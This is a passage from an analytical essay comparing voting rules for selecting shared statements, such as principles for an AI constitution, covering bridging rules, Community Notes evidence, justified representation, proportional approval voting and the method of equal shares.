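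The product rule is not on this scale because it ignores group sizes. The power mean at p = 0 also multiplies approval rates, but it gives A's rate more weight than B's. It therefore ranks 42 approvals from A and 18 from B above 30 from each, as every other power mean with p below 1 does.

### Equal groups and unequal people

Critics can object that giving groups equal weight gives people unequal weight. This is correct about blocking, since it takes 36 people in A to block a statement but only 16 in B, and the gap widens as the smaller group shrinks. The objection is less accurate about rankings, because under the minimum rule, members of whichever group likes a statement less have the most influence over its score, and for the compromise that is the larger group.

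Whether the rules violate May's anonymity condition depends on how the groups are formed. Polis formally satisfies the condition, because two participants who swapped all their votes would also swap clusters, and the result would stay the same. If the organizers assign people to groups by nationality or religion, those assignments stay fixed when people swap votes, so the result may change. The rule then openly treats a vote differently depending on who cast it.

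The unequal weight has a purpose, since treating every vote alike left B with nothing under approval voting. But the amount of extra weight has little to do with how much protection a group needs. A cluster of five gets the same veto as a cluster of 30 or 70, so each of its members has far more power than anyone else. This is hard to reconcile with Ackerman's view that how much a minority can expect to win should depend on its size. An equal veto is easier to defend if the groups are parties to an agreement that means nothing unless each of them consents.

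The dialogues that Konya and colleagues organized between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024 were one such case. They worked in partnership with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organizations. The organizers expected unequal numbers from each side and did not want to turn people away to balance them. They also needed to show each side that the other could not control the result by outnumbering them. They therefore chose "equal-power metrics", such as the minimum rule, that don't depend on each side's share of the participants.

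The organizers also had to define the groups, and they chose three: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Dividing people only into Israelis and Palestinians would have risked marginalizing Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either side. Making them a separate group gave them their own veto under the minimum rule.

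Each group first held a separate dialogue, and about 120 people then took part in a joint one. Participants wrote statements on Remesh and voted on a sample of other people's, and software predicted the missing votes. The organizers selected statements whose predicted approval rate was above a threshold in every demographic group. With many groups, a single mistaken prediction could exclude a good statement, so they also added statements that scored well under the Community Notes method. A language model condensed the selected statements, people from each side reviewed the results, and all participants then voted on the final versions.

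The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in all three groups. The top-ranked demand was for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. Another five statements, addressed to residents of the region, had at least 84% agreement in every group. These figures come from votes on the final statements, so they do not depend on the predictions.

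The case shows that the minimum rule can find substantial agreement between groups in a violent conflict. The statement with 84% support made substantive demands, calling for an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion. But the participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered, and they probably agreed with each other more than the wider Israeli and Palestinian populations would. Konya and colleagues also warn that bridging naturally favors vague or harmless statements, because these attract agreement more easily than concrete proposals.

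The task also suited bridging because a joint letter can leave out anything that one side rejects. Many decisions don't allow this. In their 2023 work on guidelines for AI assistants, Konya and colleagues acknowledged that their process does not directly handle questions that must be decided without consensus. They suggested that a simple count of approvals could replace the bridging score in such cases. In the shared example, approval voting would then decide nine of the ten places, and all nine would go to A.

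### Square-root weighting

A voting rule can compromise between equal weight for groups and equal weight for people by giving larger groups more weight, but less than in proportion to their size. Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) call this degressive proportionality in *Prosocial Media*. They regard Polis's product rule as "largely ad hoc" and describe an alternative based on square roots, which goes back to a 1946 proposal by Lionel Penrose. Gitcoin, a system for funding open-source projects, has used a version of the square-root rule.

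One way to apply the idea to the shared example is to average the two groups' approval rates, weighting each by the square root of the group's size. The square roots of 70 and 30 are about 8.4 and 5.5, so A gets 60% of the total weight and B gets 40%. Here is how this compares with the alternatives:

| Weights | Weight of one B voter relative to one A voter | Each A-statement | Compromise | Each B-statement |
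|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 1 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Square root of size | 1.53 | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.396 |
| Equal for each group | 2.33 | 0.500 | 0.619 | 0.500 |

Square-root weights are just enough to rank the compromise first. They give each voter in B about one and a half times the weight of a voter in A, while weighting the two groups equally would give each voter in B two and a third times the weight.

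Weyl and colleagues argue that large groups should get less than proportional weight because their members' errors are correlated. If 70 people rely on the same sources and make the same mistakes, their votes contain less information than 70 independent judgments would. This is a good argument when people vote on a question that has a right answer, such as whether a claim is accurate, but it is weaker when they vote on what they want. If 70 people will have to live with a principle in an AI constitution, all 70 have interests at stake, even if they think alike.

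Square-root weighting also protects a minority much less than a veto would. An A-statement still scores 0.604 when every member of B rejects it, so B could not block it at a cut-off of 0.5. On a list of ten, A-statements would again take every place below the compromise. Changing the weights in an average makes B's votes count for more, but it doesn't stop A from outvoting B wherever the two groups disagree.

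## What group vetoes cost, with evidence from Community Notes

A veto protects a group from results it rejects, but it can also block results that most people want. Community Notes is a rare case where this effect can be measured, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that decides which notes appear. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

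### How the algorithm scores a note

Polis sorts participants into clusters, but Community Notes places every rater and every note on a single scale. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original version, which Twitter built before it became X. The algorithm predicts each rating from four terms:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

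A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The baseline reflects how generous raters are overall, and leniency reflects how generous one rater is. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater's and note's positions have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ.

The algorithm starts with only the ratings and looks for the values that best reproduce them, with a penalty for large values. This penalty is five times heavier on the baseline, leniency and helpfulness than on the positions, so if only one side likes a note, the algorithm attributes the good ratings to the note's position and keeps its helpfulness low. The algorithm is given no information about politics, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that its scale matches the main political division in all 13 countries they examined (*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing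 content by design creating risks in electoral processes*).

A note with a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 gets the status "helpful" and appears under the post. A note that scores −0.08 or below gets the status "not helpful". Notes in between get the status "needs more ratings" and stay hidden. Before the final scoring, the algorithm removes raters whose earlier ratings matched the outcome less than about two thirds of the time.

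The shared example gives a rough idea of the result if its statements are notes and approval means a rating of helpful. Suppose the algorithm places everyone in group A at +1 and everyone in group B at −1, all raters are equally lenient, and the penalties are too small to matter. For the baseline, take 0.17, the value for X's full data in Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. A note's helpfulness is then the average of the two groups' approval rates, minus 0.17:

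- Each A-statement: (1.00 + 0) / 2 − 0.17 = 0.33
- Compromise: (0.57 + 0.67) / 2 − 0.17 = 0.45
- Each B-statement: (0 + 1.00) / 2 − 0.17 = 0.33

Only the compromise reaches 0.40. Group B can block a note that all of A finds helpful, but this takes 26 of B's 30 members. Blocking is easier in practice because the penalties pull real scores toward zero. X has also added a condition that a note's own position must be less than 0.5 from zero, which excludes strongly one-sided notes however helpful they are.

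### The earlier 84% rule

Until the end of February 2022, a note appeared if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". This was a supermajority rule, though researchers sometimes call it majority rule. Any 17 out of 100 raters could block a note, even if they agreed about nothing else.

A smaller bloc had no protection. With 85 raters in A and 15 in B, the 84% rule would have shown every A-statement, although B rejected them all. Under the bridging calculation above, the A-statements would still score 0.33 and stay hidden. The compromise, with about 60% approval, fails the 84% rule but passes the bridging rule.

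Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users in December 2021 to compare notes chosen by the 84% rule with notes chosen by the bridging algorithm. People who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, and people who saw bridging notes were 41% less likely. Republicans rated the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three.

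The 41% may be somewhat too high, since Twitter used the same survey to choose its algorithm. In a second survey, in April 2022, the effect was 26%, although that survey included some notes that scored too low for publication.

### What happened after the switch

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, examined whether the new rule also changed how people behaved. They compared English-language notes from the eight months before the switch, July 2021 to February 2022, with notes from the seven months after it. After the algorithm's usual filters, this left 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. (People active in both periods count twice in the second figure.)

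The same model was fitted to the ratings from each period, regardless of which rule was in force. In both periods, the raters' positions formed two humps, one on each side of zero, but the humps were less distinct after the rule changed. The same was true of the notes' positions. The humps became less distinct over several months, as one would expect if people were gradually adapting.

Bertani and colleagues also mapped who rated whose notes favorably or unfavorably, which doesn't depend on the model's positions. One measure, alignment, is how neatly contributors split into two camps that support their own side and reject the other. It is 0 if the split is no neater than chance and 1 if it is perfect.

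| Measure | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Share of links between contributors that are negative | 32% | 39% |
| Average quality score from outside judges (−100 to 100) | 15.5 | 28.8 |

Contributors rated one another more harshly after the switch, but less along party lines. Both changes were larger among people active in both periods, so newcomers alone can't explain them. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the harsher ratings may have come from a separate requirement that new contributors show their ratings match the eventual outcomes before they can write notes, because spotting a flaw in a note takes less work than checking its sources.

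Agreement between opposing groups of raters was harder to reach than a high percentage of positive ratings. When Bertani and colleagues applied both rules to the notes, the bridging rule classified a smaller share of them as either helpful or not helpful. That share grew in the months after Community Notes switched to the bridging rule.

The evidence on quality is weak. Outside judges rated 80 notes from each period, with ten judges per note. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). Bertani and colleagues picked the notes at random, regardless of their status, so the test compares what people wrote in the two periods and provides little evidence about which rule selects better notes.

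The study also cannot establish that the new rule caused the changes in behavior, because Twitter switched everyone at once and left no control group. The number of people rating notes roughly doubled between the two periods, and the platform and the news changed in other ways too. But a banner told contributors that a note now needed support from people who had disagreed in the past, which is a plausible reason for them to change how they rated.

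### How many notes appear

Most posts with a proposed note never display one. In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) counted just over a million posts with at least one proposed note between January 2021 and January 2025. Only 13.55% of them ever received a note with helpful status. The notes that did appear took an average of 26 hours to do so.

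More recent counts are of notes, and their percentages are lower because several notes can compete for one post. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, after X began letting AI accounts write notes for humans to rate. X showed 8.9% of human-written notes and 18.0% of AI-written notes.

A note can stay hidden without having been vetoed. Some notes have too few ratings for a decision, and X's algorithm blocks others because their early support comes mainly from one side. R Street Institute separated the two groups for AI-written notes. Of the roughly 22,500 still listed as needing more ratings, 7,040 had too few for a decision. This implies that the algorithm had blocked about 15,500 as one-sided, or around half of all the notes the AI accounts wrote. But even one-sided support doesn't prove that the other side objected, because its members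 may never have rated the note.

The pattern across topics is better evidence that disagreement keeps notes hidden. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

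By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation appeared. Few people defend scams, so these notes seldom divide raters. The comparison does not show how many of the hidden election notes deserved to appear, since people may write worse notes when they are angry about politics. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did look at accuracy. Its report, cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, found that accurate notes about the 2024 US election did not appear in 74% of the cases it examined.

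### How few raters can suppress a note

Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters so that they would not have to argue about which real notes were helpful. They gave each note a true helpfulness and a true position, generated about 1.8 million ratings, and ran X's published code on them. They could then count the notes that the algorithm should have shown but did not.

The algorithm hid many helpful notes even when every rater was honest. In a small test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it hid 1.3% of the helpful ones. In the larger simulations, where most raters saw few of the notes, it typically hid more than 40%. The notes in the larger simulations also varied more in helpfulness, so missing ratings may not explain the whole difference.

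Truong and colleagues then made some raters dishonest. These raters gave bad ratings to helpful notes that leaned toward one side and rated everything else honestly. Between 5% and 19% of raters were enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. The share depended on how the honest raters behaved:

- It was highest, at 19%, when honest raters had no strong divisions and chose notes to rate without regard to side.
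- Polarization among the raters lowered it.
- It also fell when raters mostly rated notes from their own side, or mostly notes from the other side.

Notes that leaned the other way were almost unaffected. X filters out unreliable raters by comparing their ratings with note outcomes, so the filter stopped working once enough dishonest raters had shifted those outcomes.

These figures assume that the dishonest raters recognize every helpful note and always mark it down. The simulation also has two camps of equal size and only one dimension of disagreement. It shows how X's code responds to dishonest raters, but not how many of them use X. Columbia Journalism Review reported one real attempt, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day, although the timing doesn't prove that the appeal was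 responsible.

The 84% rule had a similar weakness, since just over 16% of a note's raters could always block it. When a rule lets a small group protect itself, it is hard to tell whether the people blocking a note are protecting anything.

### Decision costs

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, sets out economists' standard way to weigh the benefits of a veto against its costs. Buchanan and Tullock imagined a person choosing a voting rule in advance, as Rae later did. External costs are the harm this person expects from decisions that others make against their wishes. These costs fall as a rule requires more agreement, and reach zero when everyone has a veto. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people must consent, and rise steeply near unanimity, when each remaining holdout can demand a lot in return for agreeing.

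The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. The theory gives no reason to prefer a threshold of one half, and the best threshold can differ between kinds of decision. Requiring broad agreement makes sense when a bad decision could ruin people, but routine matters need much less agreement.

Suppose a proposal would give each of the 70 people in A two units and take one unit from each of the 30 people in B. A would gain 140 units in total and B would lose 30. If B has a veto, A can offer B something worth more than 30 units in exchange for its consent, and both groups end up better off. But B knows that A would give up as much as 140, and the two may argue for a long time about where to settle. If five groups hold vetoes, each can try to capture most of the gain.

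People voting on statements can't make such offers, because they can only approve or not. The proposal fails and the net gain of 110 units is lost, unless someone finds a version that B will accept. Redrafting is therefore the main way to reduce the loss from a veto in this setting. Results for AI-written notes suggest that it can help. On political topics, 15.8% of AI-written notes appeared, compared with 5.7% of human-written ones, and raters complained less often that the AI-written notes were argumentative or speculative. The AI accounts chose which posts to write about, so easier cases may explain part of the gap.

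### Who benefits when nothing passes

Buchanan and Tullock's external costs fall to zero under unanimity only if inaction harms no one. Someone who breathes a factory's smoke suffers whether the town votes to allow it or fails to agree on a ban. A factory owner with a veto can block the ban and keep polluting without winning a vote.

Rae's 1969 argument for majority rule treated missing out on a policy one wants as seriously as living under a policy one opposes. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), Rae extended this argument to unanimity rule, pointing out that requiring everyone's consent to a change doesn't mean everyone consents to what happens without it. Melissa Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many* (2013) makes the related objection that supermajority rules favour people who prefer the status quo. McGann's defence of majority rule also relies on this advantage for the status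 quo.

Bridging rules with a cut-off have this problem in a strong form, because the majority's cluster gets a veto too. Suppose that B's members speak a language in which an AI model performs badly, and that they propose a principle requiring equally good answers in every language. Under the minimum rule with a cut-off of 0.5, the principle fails if 36 of A's 70 members do not approve it, even if none of them oppose it and they just don't see the need for it. B's own veto doesn't help, because it can only keep principles off the list, and B wants to add one.

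B's veto would work well if the model already served B's members and A's proposals threatened to change that. So whether a veto protects a minority depends on what happens if nothing passes, which can differ between two equally large and cohesive minorities.

A group can also be stuck with the default because too few people take part. In *Community Notes*, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) sorted notes from September 2024 to June 2025 by language. In languages with more than 1,000 notes, an average of 10.9% achieved helpful status. The figure was 7.3% in languages with 100 to 999 notes, and 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 had no helpful notes. Some of those 48 had only one or two notes, so a count of zero is weak evidence for them. But X already uses more lenient versions of its algorithm for small and new communities, and the gap remained.

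### When saying nothing is cheap

Defenders of bridging can reply that the default matters less when people are deciding what to say together. If a town can't agree on a pollution law, the pollution continues, whereas groups that can't agree on a joint statement can still publish their own. This is why bridging suited the peacebuilders' joint letter.

Twitter reasoned similarly about notes. Wojcik and colleagues explain that they put avoiding bad notes ahead of showing every good one, because a bad note could damage the community and the company's reputation. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, they judged the external cost of a wrong note to be high and the cost of a missing one to be low. The status of a note that needs more ratings can also still change for a while, and in the meantime anyone may reply to the post or link to a professional fact-check.

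This is a good defence if a missing note leaves everyone roughly where they were, but it is much weaker when the post itself does harm. In Twitter's experiments, people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post. If a false rumor is about a minority, people who want to believe it can help keep the note hidden, so the veto harms the group that needs protection.

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, for example, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late batch. The claim came from a screenshot taken during a one-minute lag between two updates to a data feed. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* examined 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total.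 Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, many of them citing official results, but none appeared. Most had plenty of ratings, so the obstacle was disagreement among the raters.

Showing no note also does more harm when time is short. Half of the notes that gained "helpful" status in early 2025 did so more than 15 hours after the post went up, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that posts on X get half of their reposts in about six hours. A note that eventually wins agreement may therefore appear after most of the people it could have helped have already seen the post.

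The reply is weakest for an AI constitution. If voters can't agree on how a model should handle a disputed topic, the model will still answer in some way when people ask about it. The developer's other choices and the model's training data then determine the answer, and no group of voters can veto those.

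## Proportional rules that give a minority a share of the list

A minority that wants to add a statement to the list needs places of its own. Group B's proportional share of ten places is three, which is easy to work out because the two groups approve almost entirely different statements. It is harder to work out how many places each group is entitled to when approvals overlap or when nobody knows in advance which voters form a group.

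### Justified representation

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed a minimum standard called justified representation. If n voters choose k statements, the list has one place for every n/k voters. A list fails the standard if at least n/k voters all approve the same statement but none of them approves anything on the list.

In the shared example, n/k is 100/10 = 10 voters. The list from approval voting fails because the 30 members of B approve nothing on it but agree on ten other statements. Replacing one A-statement with a B-statement would fix it.

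The standard treats any ten voters who approve the same statement as a group, regardless of cluster and even if they disagree about everything else. They lose their claim as soon as one of them approves a statement on the list.

A simple procedure always finds a list that meets the standard. It picks the statement that the most voters approve, sets those voters aside, and repeats with the voters who remain. Suppose it left out ten voters who all approve the same statement. That statement was available at every step, so each statement picked instead must have had at least ten approvals among the remaining voters. Ten such steps would have set aside all 100 voters, including those ten, so the procedure cannot leave out such a group.

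In the shared example, the procedure takes two steps, choosing an A-statement that covers the 70 members of A and a B-statement that covers the 30 members of B. Any statements can fill the other eight places, including eight more A-statements, so justified representation guarantees B only one place in ten.

Stronger versions of the standard guarantee more to larger groups. They apply to groups of at least ℓ × n/k voters who all approve at least ℓ of the same statements. For B, ℓ is 3.

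| Standard | What it guarantees group B |
|---|---|
| Justified representation | Someone in B approves at least one statement on the list |
| Proportional justified representation | At least three statements on the list each have an approver in B |
| Extended justified representation | At least one person in B approves three or more statements on the list |

The second, proportional version, which Aziz also defines, has a loophole because a different person could approve each of the three statements. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) give an example in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* with four voters and eight decisions. Every decision includes an option that two of the voters both like, so together they deserve four decisions. Two decisions that please only the first voter and two that please only the second would satisfy the proportional version, even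 though four decisions could have pleased both. The extended version rules out this outcome.

All three versions require voters to approve exactly the same statement, but people with similar views might approve slightly different wordings. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a geometric version, in which people and their possible representatives are points in a space and representation depends on the distances between them.

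### Proportional approval voting

The best-known rule that meets the extended standard is more than a century old. In the 1890s, Sweden was about to introduce universal suffrage, and conservatives who expected to become a minority pushed for proportional representation, according to *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019). Two mathematicians, Edvard Phragmén and Thorvald Thiele, proposed rival systems.

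Thiele's system is now called proportional approval voting. For each voter, the first approved statement on the list adds 1 to the list's score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The list with the highest score wins. A tenth A-statement would add 7 points (70 × 1/10), while a first B-statement would add 30.

Finding the best list can take an impractical amount of computation when there are many statements. Thiele therefore also suggested a sequential version, which Sweden used briefly in the early 1900s. This version fills the list one place at a time. If a voter already approves r statements on the list, their approval of another counts as 1/(r + 1).

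Without the compromise, successive A-statements would be worth 70, 35, 23.3, 17.5, 14, 11.7 and 10, and successive B-statements 30, 15 and 10. These are the ten highest values, so the list would have seven A-statements and three B-statements.

With the compromise on the ballot, the count goes as follows:

| Place | Next A-statement | Compromise | Next B-statement | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 30 | A |
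| 2 | 35 | 40 | 30 | Compromise |
| 3 | 28.3 | – | 20 | A |
| 4 | 20 | – | 20 | A (after a tie) |
| 5 | 15.5 | – | 20 | B |
| 6 | 15.5 | – | 11.7 | A |
| 7 | 12.7 | – | 11.7 | A |
| 8 | 10.7 | – | 11.7 | B |
| 9 | 10.7 | – | 8.3 | A |
| 10 | 9.3 | – | 8.3 | A |

The compromise wins second place because everyone in A already has a statement they approve on the list. Its 40 supporters in A therefore count for half a vote each and its 20 supporters in B for a full vote each, for a total of 40 points. The tie for fourth place doesn't affect the final list because the loser wins the next place.

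The resulting list has seven A-statements, two B-statements and the compromise. Twenty members of B approve three of these statements and the other ten approve two. The list receives 610 approvals in total, compared with 700 under approval voting, because members of A approve seven or eight of its statements instead of all ten.

The full version of proportional approval voting chooses the same list here, but the sequential version is less reliable in general. With six or more places, the sequential version can fail even basic justified representation. Aziz and colleagues construct an example with 1,199 voters and ten places in which 120 voters get no candidate they approve, although they all approve the same one and are just numerous enough to deserve a place.

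### The method of equal shares

Peters and Skowron proposed another rule, now known as the method of equal shares, which gives every voter the same amount of imaginary money to spend on statements. In the shared example, each voter could start with $1 and each statement could cost $10, so the 100 voters could together afford ten statements.

Only people who approve a statement pay for it. They split the cost equally, but anyone who can't afford an equal part pays whatever they have left, and the others make up the difference. At each step, the rule selects the statement that requires the lowest payment from each supporter who can pay in full. It stops when no remaining statement has supporters who can together cover its cost.

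The steps in the shared example are:

1. An A-statement would cost each of its 70 supporters about 14 cents. The compromise would cost 17 cents each and a B-statement 33 cents each, so the rule buys an A-statement.
2. The A-statements remain the cheapest until A runs out of money, which happens after seven of them.
3. Members of B still have $1 each. A B-statement costs 33 cents each, while the compromise would now cost its 20 supporters in B 50 cents each. The rule buys three B-statements, and B runs out of money too.

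The list contains seven A-statements and three B-statements, as if the compromise had not been on the ballot. This result is better for B, since each of its 30 members now approves three statements on the list, but no statement on the list has support from both groups.

The method meets the extended standard, as proportional approval voting does, and a computer can work out the result quickly. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2020), which uses the method's original name, Rule X, shows that the method also works when the options have different costs, as projects in a city budget do.

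### Who gives up a place for common ground

Under sequential proportional approval voting, the compromise takes a place that would otherwise have gone to B. Phragmén objected to this kind of result in 1899. In an example that Peters and Skowron adapt from his article, 3,000 voters support one party, 1,000 support another, and everyone also approves one consensus candidate. Thiele's rule fills the five places with the consensus candidate and four members of the larger party. This result scores 7,850 points, while replacing one of the four with a member of the smaller party would score 7,750.

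The smaller party has a quarter of the voters but no representative of its own. Phragmén considered this a serious flaw because it would give a small party a reason not to agree on any candidate with a larger party. Equal shares elects the consensus candidate along with three members of the larger party and one of the smaller. Every voter pays 20 cents for the consensus candidate, which leaves the smaller party just enough for one candidate of its own.

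Phragmén's own rule, which gives voters money gradually instead of all at once, produces the same loss as Thiele's rule in the shared example. It also chooses seven A-statements, two B-statements and the compromise.

Peters and Skowron trace the disagreement to whether proportionality means giving voters a fair share of satisfaction or a fair share of power. In their example, six voters fill 12 places. Three voters approve the same three candidates, plus one more each that nobody else approves. The other three each approve three candidates that nobody else approves.

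Thiele's rule elects three candidates for the first half of the electorate and nine for the second, so every voter has three approved candidates. If the halves had equal power and filled six places each, voters in the first half would have four approved candidates each and voters in the second half only two. Equal power therefore favors cohesive groups, because one place can satisfy all their members. Someone who thinks B should get three places because it has 30% of the voters is relying on equal power.

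### Adding the requirement to a bridging rule

The smoothed product rule selects the compromise and nine A-statements, a list that still fails justified representation. The ten members of B who reject the compromise approve nothing on the list. Ten voters are just enough to deserve a place, and these ten all approve the ten B-statements.

If one of those ten people had approved the compromise, the same list would have passed. It would still have failed the stronger standards, because only one of its statements would have had any support in B.

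Replacing one A-statement with a B-statement fixes the basic failure by giving every voter something they approve, and it lowers the list's total product score only from 0.651 to 0.634. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss by dividing the best possible score without the justified representation requirement by the best possible score with it, and calls the ratio the price of justified representation. Here the ratio is about 1.03, where 1 would mean no loss.

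The loss can be much larger for bridging scores such as the minimum rule. In the worst case, meeting the requirement divides the list's score by k, the number of places, so a list of ten could lose nine tenths of its score. The loss can't be larger because some list always meets the requirement and includes the highest-scoring statement, and ten statements can't score more than ten times as much as the best one.

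Such large losses require unusual patterns of approval. If the voters divide into g groups, each with a statement that all its members approve, one statement per group is enough to represent everyone. The other k − g places can go to the highest-scoring statements, so the best total score without the representation requirement is at most k/(k − g) times the best total with it. For two groups and ten places, that limit is 1.25 times.

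### Comments on campus protests

Revel and colleagues tested the requirement on real comments from two Remesh sessions in the summer of 2024, each with about 300 Americans. Participants answered ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble, and voted on some of each other's answers. Software predicted the remaining votes.

For each question, the researchers picked eight comments using three different scores:

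- Engagement: the number of people who approve a comment, as in approval voting.
- Diverse approval: the minimum rule, applied to left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants.
- Perspective API: an automated rating of the comment's text for qualities such as nuance, compassion and respect. It doesn't use the votes at all.

They then picked the comments again with an algorithm that first ensures justified representation, then fills the remaining places by score. In the table, people are unrepresented if they approve none of the eight comments.

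| Score | Lists that met the requirement unaided | Unrepresented before | Unrepresented after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 30% | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 50% | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 100% | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

(The paper's figures for individual questions give slightly different averages for Perspective API: 5% unrepresented before the change, and a price of 1.12.)

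The bridging score did only a little better than engagement, which suggests that choosing comments that three political groups each approve of doesn't ensure that most individuals approve of at least one. When participants described what makes a protest appropriate, 28% approved of none of the eight comments that the minimum rule chose. Adding the requirement reduced this to 9%.

Enforcing the requirement lowered scores only slightly because the algorithm never needed more than two comments to meet it, which left at least six places for the highest-scoring comments. Even this small loss was avoidable. The Perspective lists already met the requirement, but the algorithm picks widely approved comments first without checking whether the original list meets it.

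It is less clear why a score based only on text represented people so well. Revel and colleagues suggest that thoughtful comments may appeal to a broader range of people. But they note that Remesh's software may predict more agreement with longer comments, which tend to get higher Perspective scores. If so, the result could be partly an artefact of the predicted votes.

The study covers one topic and re-ranks old comments, so it can't show how people would react to the new lists. It also concerns comments, which readers can ignore if they disagree, unlike the principles in an AI constitution. This difference exposes two limits of giving each group a share.

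### Statements a minority wants to stop

Under either proportional rule, seven of the ten principles come from A. Suppose one of them is that the model should not discuss B's religion. B's two or three principles don't remove it. Three representatives on a committee could argue against a bad proposal and look for allies before the committee voted, but a principle on the list takes effect without another vote.

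One reply is to let people vote against statements. Kraiczy and colleagues developed rules for both positions described earlier, one in which blocking a candidate counts against a group's share of the places and one in which it doesn't. To apply these rules to the shared example, we assume that each group opposes all of the other group's statements, and we leave out the compromise.

If blocking a statement counts as much as electing one, each of the 20 remaining statements is a win for either A or B. A's proportional share is 14 wins and B's is six. A list of seven A-statements and three B-statements gives B six wins, because three of its own statements are on the list and three of A's are off it. A list of four A-statements and no B-statements also gives B six wins, all from blocking. Proportional approval voting, extended to negative votes, gives the two lists the same score. B might strongly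 prefer one of them, but the ballots don't show which.

Kraiczy and colleagues' theorem about proportional approval voting guarantees a group in B's position an average of at least 3.6 wins per member. This general guarantee is lower than the full share.

Groups can also waste influence by blocking statements that would have lost anyway. In one of the paper's examples, five voters choose one of three candidates, a, b and c. Three voters approve b and oppose a, the other two approve c, and nobody supports a. Under a version of Phragmén's rule, the three voters spend their money blocking a, and the other two then elect c. If the three had not opposed a, they would have elected b. Kraiczy and colleagues propose ways to cancel such pointless vetoes, but no perfect solution exists for this rule or for proportional approval voting.

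Kraiczy and colleagues instead treat blocking separately, so that a group doesn't lose any of its own share by blocking a statement. They add an "opposition tax" to equal shares, which multiplies a statement's price by its number of supporters divided by its margin of supporters over opponents. If all 30 members of B oppose every A-statement, the price of each rises from $10 to $17.50 (10 × 70/40), and A can afford only four. The rule excludes any statement that doesn't have more supporters than opponents.

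The outcome depends heavily on which group votes against the other's statements:

| Who opposes the other group's statements | A-statements on the list | B-statements on the list | Empty places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Only B | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Both groups | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The tax works well for B unless A objects to B's statements. In that case B loses its entire share, because each of its statements has 70 opponents and only 30 supporters. A majority could therefore use negative votes to undo proportional representation, even if its members oppose the minority's statements only slightly.

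Neither approach lets B choose a particular statement to stop. The tax limits A to four statements, but the one about B's religion could be among them. Kraiczy and colleagues think that counting blocked and elected candidates equally is more natural for selecting statements or making laws, and that the tax is better suited to electing representatives.

### Principles that have to fit together

A set of instructions needs to be reasonably consistent, whereas a committee can include people who disagree about everything. If the list contains one principle that favors the common good and another that favors individual liberty, its proportions don't determine which applies when the two conflict. The developer has to decide, or leave the decision to the model as it answers.

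One way to avoid contradictions is to treat the constitution as a series of yes-or-no decisions and share those out proportionally. *Proportional Public Decisions* (Skowron and Górecki, 2022) proved that proportional approval voting and the method of equal shares give strong guarantees when the decisions are independent. Chandak and colleagues studied a more general model that allows any number of options per decision. Their rules are designed to give a group that makes up 30% of the voters and agrees on half of the decisions its way on about 15% of all decisions.

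Chandak and colleagues also tested the idea on data from the Moral Machine, a survey about ethical dilemmas involving self-driving cars. They trained a model of each country's preferences and used these models to vote on new dilemmas. When the countries' views differed enough, proportional rules distributed satisfaction much more fairly than a single model trained on responses from all countries. But the dilemmas were separate cases, and the researchers acknowledge that many real decisions depend on one another.

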